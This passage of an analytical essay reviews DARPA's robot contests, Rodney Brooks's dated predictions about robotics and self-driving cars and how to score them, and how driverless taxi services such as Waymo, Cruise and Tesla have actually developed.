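| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 teams qualified and none finished; the best car went 7.4 miles |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 teams started and five finished; Stanford won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
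| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 teams started and six finished; Carnegie Mellon won in about 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Robotics Challenge finals, June 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks in one hour | 23 teams competed and three completed every task; KAIST of South Korea won in 44 minutes 28 seconds |

In the 2004 desert race, the Carnegie Mellon vehicle Sandstorm went further than any other, but got stuck after 7.4 miles. In the 2005 race, nineteen months later, five vehicles finished, each travelling about eighteen times that distance. Sandstorm came second, and one of the five took more than twelve hours, well over the ten-hour limit. A forecaster who had concluded from the 2004 result that the technology was far away would soon have been proved wrong.

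The desert races left out most of what makes driving difficult. DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced map coordinates shortly before the start, so the cars had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles but did not have to choose a route. They met no pedestrians or oncoming cars, and officials could pause one car to keep it away from another.

The Urban Challenge added junctions, parking, California traffic rules and other moving cars, some robotic and some driven by professionals. The MIT and Cornell robots collided at low speed, but both finished. The course still had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the robots did not have to handle unpredictable behavior by members of the public.

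Brooks thinks this was the contest that made people see self-driving cars as practical. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams within two years, and driverless taxis eventually followed. But the contest could not show whether such cars were safe enough to sell. The six finishers drove about 360 miles in total, while Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so even perfect runs would have provided almost no evidence about the cars' risk of fatal accidents.

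### Brooks's humanoids and the 2015 finals

Brooks himself once argued for humanoids. In the 1990s his group at MIT built one called Cog, planned as a five-year project, to study whether intelligence depends on having a body. He says he used a slide in 1998 with much the same pitch as today's humanoid companies, which argue that a machine shaped like a person can work in buildings and use tools designed for people.

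Brooks's change of mind deserves some weight because, unlike most of today's investors, he has tried the idea and knows where it went wrong. But a good personal computer in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, half of what Moravec estimated was needed to match a guppy's brain. The failure of humanoids with so little computing power is weak evidence about humanoids with a hundred thousand times more. His current doubts therefore have to rest on what has gone wrong since then, especially with hands.

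The DARPA Robotics Challenge was the largest public test of humanoid robots of its time. DARPA started it after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when people had to do dangerous work that robots could not. In the 2015 finals, each robot had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross or clear rubble and climb stairs. Each also had to do a surprise task, which on the second day was to move a plug from one outlet to another. The robots carried their own power, and DARPA degraded the radio link to the operators for much of the course, as Robohub reported. Nineteen of the 23 teams scored at least one point, and ten scored more than half of the points available.

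The public mostly remembers the robots' falls, videos of which spread widely. Robots toppled over while getting out of the vehicle, reaching for the door and crossing the rubble. Running Man finished second, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes 26 seconds, and then fell over while celebrating for the crowd. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP fell, got up again and finished third in 55 minutes 15 seconds. Ackerman, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, thought getting up after a fall was exactly what a disaster robot should be able to do.

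Two of the top three teams avoided walking wherever they could. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs, and CHIMP had tracks on its limbs. These designs are a precedent for Brooks's prediction that future "humanoids" will have wheels for feet.

Observers disagreed about what the finals meant. Popular Science ran the headline *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (Sofge, 2015). FedScoop reported that DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, called the competition "only the beginning of a future in which robots can work alongside people" after disasters. The Robot Report published the argument that most of the top teams were among the world's leading experts, so DARPA could hardly have funded better candidates. If so, the falls showed the state of the art. Some roboticists blamed their own field's habits. They wanted universities to aim for consistent results instead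 of videos of rare successes, and to take dull problems such as overheating seriously.

Even the successful runs made the robots look more capable than they were, because human operators watched through the cameras and told them what to do. Each team's score also came from its best run over two days. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of completing each of eight tasks, and the tasks are independent. It completes all eight in 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of its runs, but with two attempts it has a 68% chance of at least one perfect score. A customer who used the same robot every day would see it fail at least one task in more than half of its runs.

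### What a contest result predicts

The contests were a better guide to what would become possible than to when people could buy it. After the Urban Challenge, it was reasonable to think that a computer could one day drive in a city, and that was right. The people who built the winning cars went on to build the driverless car industry. But thirty-nine years after Dickmanns's van drove down the autobahn, driverless cars are still rare.

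Failures also misled people. DARPA's 2004 desert race looked like a disaster, but the next year's race was a success. The robots' falls in 2015 are now weak evidence too, since learned controllers keep humanoids on their feet much more reliably. Skeptics who cite an embarrassing video to argue for long timelines make the same mistake as enthusiasts who cite an impressive one to argue for short timelines.

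The conditions that the organisers left out of the contests are a better guide to the remaining wait. The driving contests excluded the public, and the Robotics Challenge allowed human operators. No DARPA contest ran a robot for even a week, so none tested long-term reliability, which mattered to customers for the mobile robots of the 1980s and 1990s. Moravec wrote in 1999 that these customers rejected machines that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would forgive a breakdown after six months without trouble.

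## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and how to score them

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. The list is an unusually complete record of what a skeptical roboticist expected. Moravec's forecasts, by contrast, are scattered across thirty years of books, papers and interviews, and he moved the dates several times.

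The predictions on the list use three kinds of date. NET stands for "no earlier than", so NET 2030 means that something will not happen before 2030. BY 2030 means that it will happen by the end of that year. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. Companies had mass-produced cars for a century, and engineers had flown liquid-fuelled rockets for 75 years, so he considered electric cars and reusable rockets easy. A hyperloop, which would shoot passenger capsules through a tube, needed many things that nobody had invented, so he put it beyond 2050. He described anything that nobody had yet shown in a laboratory as "a long, long way off". He admitted that this method could still be too optimistic. It would have led him to expect IPv6, the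 internet's newer addressing system, to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the kind.

### The robotics and AI entries

The table lists ten of the 14 entries on robotics and AI and shows how Brooks judged each outcome in his reviews up to July 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct |
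| Venture capitalists realise that adding deep learning to a product is not enough | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic, since many realised it sooner |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no repetitive patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; called correct early |
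| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task; called correct early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
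| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not in my lifetime | Open |

Several entries have separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product, so a good video cannot settle the whole entry. On the home entry, for example, Brooks (2026) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no home robot had crossed a cluttered house and climbed even a single step. Amazon's Astro and the Matic vacuum cleaner navigate well but cannot climb. He did not count small four-legged robots, which flail their legs too fast to be safe around children and can only scramble about in a home.

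Brooks saw progress in suction grippers, which had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, but very slow improvement in hands with jointed fingers. The entry has no test for when a hand becomes dexterous. When a reader asked for one in 2018, Brooks joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it.

### The revision of July 2026

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables and scored seven entries ahead of time, calling six correct. Besides the two robot entries in the table, he was confident that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the largest US cities before 2028. He was also confident that before 2027 no major city would clear human drivers out of a large area, electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales, and paying customers would not fly to orbit regularly. The seventh prediction, that tourists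 would fly to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong because one of the two companies was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights to work on a Moon lander. The revision left 19 predictions open, none due before 2030.

Calling a prediction correct before its date is itself a forecast, so the six successes are provisional. The three entries dated 2027 had about five months left when Brooks called them correct, and in early December 2026 they still look safe. The two robot entries and the fifty-city entry run for a year longer. Brooks is very likely right about the robots, because a product that helps old people out of bed could hardly reach customers by the end of 2027 if no laboratory can yet do it reliably.

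In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" overall, though he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. Strictly, a NET date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so it cannot be too optimistic. But Brooks evidently also treats the dates as rough estimates of when events will happen. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home-robot products were "in real danger" because nobody had shown one in a laboratory, which makes sense only if he expected the products around those dates.

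### Dates that can fail in only one direction

*Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) lists 14 predictions to date as accurate, one as too pessimistic and, for the first time, one as too optimistic. Most of the dates Brooks gave were hard to get wrong. Of the 53 dates in his three tables, 36 are NET ("no earlier than") and six are "not in my lifetime", so 42 can fail only if something happens too soon. New technology is usually late, so anyone who doubted every promise made in 2018 would have been right about most of them.

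The other eleven dates, ten BY dates and one plain year, would be wrong if progress was too slow. Five of these are for things engineers had to build by the end of 2026. Brooks got two right. A private company flew people to the edge of space 18 days before his deadline of the end of 2018, and an American rocket put people into orbit by 2021. He missed the other three. A second American company launched people into orbit in 2024, two years late. The weekly tourist flights did not happen, and by his own judgement neither did the conversational agent. Five cases are too few to measure anything precisely, but they suggest that he is much better at predicting what will not happen soon than at predicting when something will happen.

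A NET prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to how hard the technology is. Brooks correctly predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage would let cars park themselves before 2023. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) wrote that both ideas seemed entirely doable and that nobody was working on them because companies were intent on full self-driving. He asked whether he deserved credit.

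He had given one answer the year before, when he refused to let more optimistic forecasters blame the pandemic for their misses. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he argued that people underestimate delays of every kind, and that his dates were about this tendency. His argument is fair if we want to know when a product will arrive, but weaker if we want to know whether robots are hard to build, because we can't learn that from a garage nobody tried to build.

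### When the forecaster marks his own work

Brooks also decides what counts as the predicted event. His most generous decision concerned the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. In January 2022 he saw three candidates: transformers (the network design behind today's language models), foundation models and unsupervised learning. All three came out of deep learning, and Brooks wrote that if they were all he got, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". A year earlier he had called GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a mirage that was too unreliable for any serious product.

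After ChatGPT, which is also a transformer, became famous, Brooks counted language models as the next big thing, arriving in 2023. He has a point about the timing, because he wrote in 2018 that researchers would already be working on whatever it turned out to be, and the main paper on transformers had come out in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. But his prediction specified something beyond deep learning, and in the same review he describes language models as built on deep networks with many more layers, so he earned the bad grade by the standard he had set in advance.

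Brooks was also generous in scoring his prediction that the press would write that the era of deep learning was over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he thought reporters were not quite ready to write this. A year later he counted the prediction as correct, mainly because The Economist had run the headline "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", which is a much weaker claim. When a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks had replied that he meant only that the hype would burst and move on to something different. The largest wave of hype so far has since formed around deep learning.

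He scored some other predictions strictly. He marked the entry on venture capitalists as too pessimistic, which he blamed on his frustration with them. But investors have since valued the robot-learning company Physical Intelligence very highly, so his original complaint may have been more accurate than his correction. He also failed himself on the conversational agent because language models have no lasting memory of their own. ChatGPT could by then draw on a user's earlier conversations, which a more lenient judge might have accepted.

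His errors as a judge therefore don't all favor him, but they still make the totals unreliable, because another careful reader could score several predictions differently. One of the dates also changed. The first driverless taxi service was NET 2022 in the original list and the next three reviews, but NET 2021 in the January 2022 review. This looks like a copying error and doesn't change his score, but an independent record would have prevented it.

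### The taxi entry

Brooks has not yet scored the prediction that matters most to his reputation. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark the prediction as wrong, because Waymo's cars get help from people.

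Brooks had just created a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened although companies have not delivered what they promised. Sometimes this is plainly reasonable. He predicted when people would be able to buy flying cars, and companies now use that name for electric helicopters that have no wheels and cannot move on the ground. These should not count as cars, but the taxis are harder to judge.

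There is a good case for leaving the entry open. Brooks wrote in 2018 that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", so he did not add this condition later as an excuse. Waymo's annualised revenue was about $350 million in his January 2026 review, but revenue is not profit, and every person who helps the cars adds to the cost. His objection to the pick-up points also has some basis, because Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his own door. The cars sometimes cannot proceed without human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests for it piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions.

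One argument for marking the prediction wrong is that a passenger can order a car, get in and cross the city with nobody at the wheel, which is what most readers in 2018 would have taken the prediction to mean. Another is that Brooks's definition of driverless has become stricter. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) said it meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". That rules out teleoperation, but Waymo's staff mostly provide remote assistance, such as telling a car to turn left instead of right. By January 2021 he disqualified any service with a "person in the loop". When he rode in cars from Waymo's rival Cruise in 2022, he called them "truly driverless", but he changed his mind after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

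Brooks's scoring in July 2026 is harder to defend. He relaxed his definition for the fifty-city entry, agreeing to count taxis that a remote person can help. This did not hurt his score, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and expected to reach ten in 2026. He did not apply the relaxed definition to the NET 2032 entry, which it would have turned into a clear miss.

A fair scorer has to use the same definition for both entries. If that definition includes Waymo's service, Brooks was wrong by about eight years. He can still argue that the service is not a viable business, but then he should say what profit, or what rate of human help, would make it one. Until he does, the best reading is that he was far too pessimistic about when people could use such a taxi but may yet be right about when it will be profitable.

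### A worked example with the Brier score

Forecasters who give probabilities often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

*N* is the number of events, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

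Suppose companies promise 20 inventions by a certain year and only two arrive. A pessimist who gave each of them a 5% chance scores

(2 × 0.95² + 18 × 0.05²) / 20 = 0.0925

Someone who gave each of them 10% scores

(2 × 0.90² + 18 × 0.10²) / 20 = 0.09

The table compares them with two other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 60% for all 20 | 0.34 |
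| Pessimist | 5% for all 20 | 0.0925 |
| Someone who knows only that a tenth of such promises come true | 10% for all 20 | 0.09 |
| Someone who can tell the inventions apart | 60% for the two that arrive, 5% for the rest | 0.018 |

The pessimist scores far better than the enthusiast with no idea which two inventions will arrive, so outscoring enthusiasts is weak evidence of insight into particular technologies. The last forecaster has that insight, which cuts the score to about a fifth of that of the flat forecasts.

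A single disputed result can also change the score a lot in this example. If only one of the 20 inventions had arrived, the pessimist's score would be 0.0475. If a judge decided that a second had arrived too, as with Waymo's taxis, the score would nearly double to 0.0925.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Brooks, because he gave dates without probabilities. A "no earlier than" date might mean that he was 95% sure or only 70% sure, and a miss would worsen his score much more at 95%. Many of his predictions also depend on each other. Driverless taxis could not reach fifty cities before they had reached ten, so slow progress would make both predictions right for the same reason.

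### What would show skill

One way to score Brooks's predictions is to check whether events happened in the order his dates imply. This test doesn't reward general pessimism, because adding ten years to every date leaves the order unchanged. In 2018 a reader told Brooks that the order was more informative than the dates, and Brooks agreed that the order was part of his analysis.

Brooks got the order of his self-driving car predictions wrong. He expected special freeway lanes first, then garages where cars park themselves, and taxis that go anywhere in a district about a decade later. The taxis came first, at least for passengers, and the lanes and garages have not arrived. He later conceded that he had perhaps been projecting his own preferred solution onto the industry. The order of his robotics predictions cannot be checked yet, because so few of the machines exist in any form.

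The best evidence in Brooks's favor is his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. It can be checked against industry sales figures, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist for it at the time. In January 2023 he worried that they were right, because electric cars had reached 6% of sales after growing 68% in a year. At that rate they would have made up 28% by 2025, but their actual share that year was under 8.5%. The prediction was risky and turned out right, though it has little to do with robots.

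Brooks's choice of questions limits what his record can show. Most entries respond to other people's promises, and a list of doubts about such promises is badly suited to catching unexpectedly fast progress. Two of the biggest changes since 2018 were not on it. He did not foresee language models, or that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by 2018, would reach 582 launches by the start of 2026. He does deserve credit for knowing some of his limits. He nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in the subject.

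Nobody appears to have published an independent scoring of the whole list, and journalists have mostly accepted Brooks's own scores. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), a summary of a newspaper article, called most of the predictions "spot-on". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented him as the man to put the hype in perspective. It also suggested that skeptics were vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, a verdict that soon looked premature as Waymo expanded.

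Readers on the forum Hacker News were more critical. In the discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one complained that Brooks's criterion for self-driving was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Another said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should use an outside forecasting platform such as Metaculus. This is good advice, because such a platform would fix the wording in advance, have someone else decide the result and record what other people expected on the same day. Brooks could then compare his record with that of informed forecasters, who are much harder to beat than the executives he was answering.

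### The predictions for 2026 to 2035

In March 2025 Brooks made five more predictions, for 2026 to 2035. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* deals with quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural network, and language models. Brooks calls the predictions directional, because they describe how each field will develop and do not date particular events.

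**Humanoids.** Brooks predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near, unless someone invents new types of mechanical system. His original window for dexterous hands was 2030 to 2040, so the new prediction in effect rules out the first six years. The word "pathetic" makes the dexterity prediction hard to score, because Brooks himself expects that deployed hands may improve markedly and still deserve it.

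**Self-driving cars.** Brooks thinks Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States or companies abandon them, and that "no one else matters". He expects the result to depend on how often a human has to help (the intervention rate), because this determines whether the cars make a profit. He does not predict whether the two companies will succeed, but he would clearly be wrong if, for instance, Tesla built a large and profitable driverless service while they struggled.

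**Language models.** Brooks predicts that useful language models will be able to explain which data led to their answers, and that companies will compete over mechanisms that keep the models "boxed in". In his first review, he counted Gemini's links to sources and the rapid improvement of coding assistants as signs of this. Almost any commercial product has some controls around it, so it is hard to imagine a result he would have to count as a failure of the second prediction. A source link is much less than an account of which training data produced an answer, and language models have become very useful without giving such an account.

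These predictions are harder to score than the ones from 2018. The January 2026 review offers a better test in its list of problems with the humanoids that companies were promoting. According to Brooks, the robots' batteries lasted minutes and they could not recharge themselves. They needed a person to help them up after a fall, and a teleoperator controlled every demonstration of manipulation that people could watch in person. They could not use several fingers to grasp something out of sight, handle several small objects in one hand, or physically support a frail person.

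Anyone can check each of these points separately, and some will probably change long before 2036. CHIMP already got up after a fall at the DARPA finals in 2015, and a better battery would be little evidence of better hands. The points about fingers and physical support are much closer to what Brooks is predicting. If customers were using robots that could do those things without a teleoperator before 2036, he would be wrong, even if he still found their hands pathetic.

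## Self-driving cars: industry promises, roboticists' forecasts and the outcome

Brooks wrote his predictions about self-driving cars in response to executives who were promising such cars within a few years. Roboticists inside the industry also made promises. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers every day, so all these forecasts can be compared with results, which is not yet possible for most forecasts about humanoids.

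Driving is an easier control problem than housework. Brooks points out that a program driving a car controls three things: the steering angle, the motor's torque and the pressure on the brake. A humanoid has around 80 joints. A robot hand also has to touch objects in the right way, whereas a car has to avoid touching them. Success with self-driving cars is therefore only weak evidence that dexterous robot hands will follow soon.

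### The six levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
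| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Carmakers sell level 2 systems widely. Level 3 cars are very rare and level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers.

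A level 4 system is built for a set of conditions called its operational design domain, such as certain streets in one city, below a certain speed and without snow. Within those conditions, nobody in the car has to watch the road or be able to drive. If a sensor fails or the car meets something it cannot handle, the system has to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over. At level 3, a person has to deal with the problem.

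A shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that crosses Los Angeles can both be level 4, so the label isn't a measure of how useful a car is. An executive who promised "self-driving cars" in 2016 could have meant either of these, or a level 5 car that anyone could buy.

### What executives and roboticists expected

In his January 2026 review, Brooks reproduced a chart of twenty predictions that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier. By his count, none of those eighteen had come true, even late.

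Well-known promises from those years fit this pattern. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said the company would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen instead closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system, in 2022. Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis, or driverless taxis, would be on the road the following year, but Tesla now has about 1,300.

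Other promises were partly fulfilled, but late. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a driverless ride service in big cities in 2019, and its subsidiary Cruise opened a small one to the public in San Francisco in 2022. Brooks is a skeptic and chose famous promises for his tally, so it doesn't measure how well executives forecast in general.

Some roboticists were too optimistic as well. Chris Urmson was the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won DARPA's Urban Challenge, and he later ran Google's self-driving project. In a 2015 TED talk, he said that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. Four and a half years later, the project had become a company called Waymo but had not opened its driverless service to the general public. Karl Iagnemma, an MIT roboticist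 who co-founded the company nuTonomy, aimed to have a commercial fleet of driverless taxis in Singapore in 2018, but the fleet never appeared.

Urmson gave a better forecast in 2016, when he said that the wait might be three years or thirty. He correctly expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and much later to difficult ones. Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge before he moved to Toyota's research institute, was also right in January 2017. He said that nobody in the industry was close to level 5, but he thought it quite possible that several companies would have level 4 cars in particular places within a decade.

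The roboticists' forecasts succeeded because they specified where the cars would drive. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in sunny Phoenix suburbs with wide streets. A 2017 forecast that one company would do this in one easy area within three or four years would have been correct. Most of the promises that failed were about cars that could go anywhere or about enormous fleets.

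The Phoenix service is also awkward for Brooks. The tables in his 2026 reviews put the first driverless taxi service in a major American city no earlier than 2021, even if it was restricted to fixed stops and to certain weather and times of day. He can exclude Waymo's service because it ran in the suburbs or because remote staff helped the cars, but it was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 2020.

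### Cruise's failure and Waymo's growth

Cruise was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, and for a while looked like the leader. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A level 4 car should normally pull over after a crash, but here doing so made her injuries worse.

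California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Cruise had shown earlier signs of trouble. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates on San Francisco's streets. Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, but Cruise's had about 60. The samples were small, with about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Driverless companies also have to report minor bumps that an Uber driver might not mention, but this difference in reporting cannot explain the gap between Waymo and Cruise, since both had to report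 them. One company's good safety record is therefore weak evidence about another's safety.

Waymo expanded more slowly at first. It opened in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, and was in five cities by the end of 2025. In September 2026 it started taking passengers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, or 15 cities if San José is included. Waymo admits riders gradually, so a city can be counted before everyone there can order a ride. Service opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square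 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

In July, Brooks expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, but it had already passed that number by September. He had ruled out fifty cities before 2028 because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 after doubling in 2026. Waymo has instead nearly tripled in 2026, from five cities to 14, so it now needs to grow about 3.6-fold to reach fifty. If it nearly triples again in 2027, it will have about 39 cities at the end of that year. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

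The margin could be even smaller under Brooks's original wording, which referred to fifty of the hundred biggest American cities. Waymo's Phoenix service also covers parts of Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, all among the hundred, but Brooks counts the whole area as one city. Counting each municipality separately would already bring the total well above 14.

Waymo's ridership has grown less smoothly than its service area. The company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May because of several safety incidents, and it did not start returning them until the end of July.

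Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 18% more than in the second quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests this may be because Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers, sent some cars to prepare new areas, or positioned them badly while the freeways were only partly open to them. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed, which matters because only the first would suggest weak demand.

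Waymo had at least 3,800 cars nationwide in September. Herger guessed that they gave about 4 million rides a month, assuming 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a record of 1.53 million for all of California, because Los Angeles has over 900 of the cars. If cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, the national total is closer to 2.7 million.

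### Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Amazon's Zoox uses a vehicle with no steering wheel. In January 2026 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, only to people who had applied. In July, Brooks thought its San Francisco service had grown but was still not really open to the public.

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with ten or twelve cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October, Musk said there would be 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. A month later, he was talking about doubling the fleet from around 30. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that taxis without a steering wheel were years away from realistic deployment.

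By August, Tesla's Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early September, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven a total of one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The fleet now has more than 1,300 vehicles. They include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and operates in Austin and Dallas (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Brooks was therefore proved wrong about the Cybercab within a year, unless a service in two cities is too small to count as realistic deployment.

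It is less clear how well Tesla's cars drive. The company has not said how many of its 10 million autonomous miles had a supervisor aboard. In July it reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rate Waymo estimates for Austin, ordinary drivers would have had only about one injury crash over that distance, so a clean record would not be surprising.

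China has fleets of similar importance. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three quarters of the number Waymo gave in California a year later. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had nearly 1,000 robotaxis by November 2025. Brooks's remark that only Waymo and Zoox matter was about the United States. If both failed there, the technology would probably continue in China.

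### What remote assistants do

Brooks described an encounter with a Waymo outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck was parked on his steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out behind it, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more. It then paused, turned partly uphill, stopped for a few seconds and drove off. He inferred that the car had called for help, that a person had marked a spot on the road for it to drive to, and that the car had then planned the rest of the route itself.

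In remote assistance, the car sends questions to a person but keeps avoiding obstacles by itself, so the connection can be slow without causing a crash. Waymo explained in 2024 that its cars ask for this help much as a person might phone a friend, and that the car stays in control throughout.

Brooks thinks this falls short of driverless. He counts three groups of people who support each car. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote workers send the cars instructions, and gig workers using an app called Honk earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He writes that such a service looks like level 4 to an outsider but is "somewhat less than that in reality".

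Brooks is mistaken about the definition. SAE's standard has included remote assistance since 2021, and defines it as advice that helps a driverless car continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. A car that gets such advice can still be level 4 if it drives itself and can reach a safe state without the advice. Brooks is more convincing about what the companies promised, because few people who heard executives talk about self-driving cars in 2017 would have expected staff in a control room to help the cars.

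The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why the control room matters. Drivers there have to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. Waymo's cars could do this, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Brooks. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

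Remote assistance is cheap when cars run into trouble at different times, because a few people can look after many cars. Those few people can't keep up when one event stops all the cars at once. Brooks raises the prospect of an earthquake, which might also cut the phone network and keep the gig workers at home. The level 4 requirement to stop safely is also a problem in such an event, because dozens of cars stopped at once can block a fire engine.

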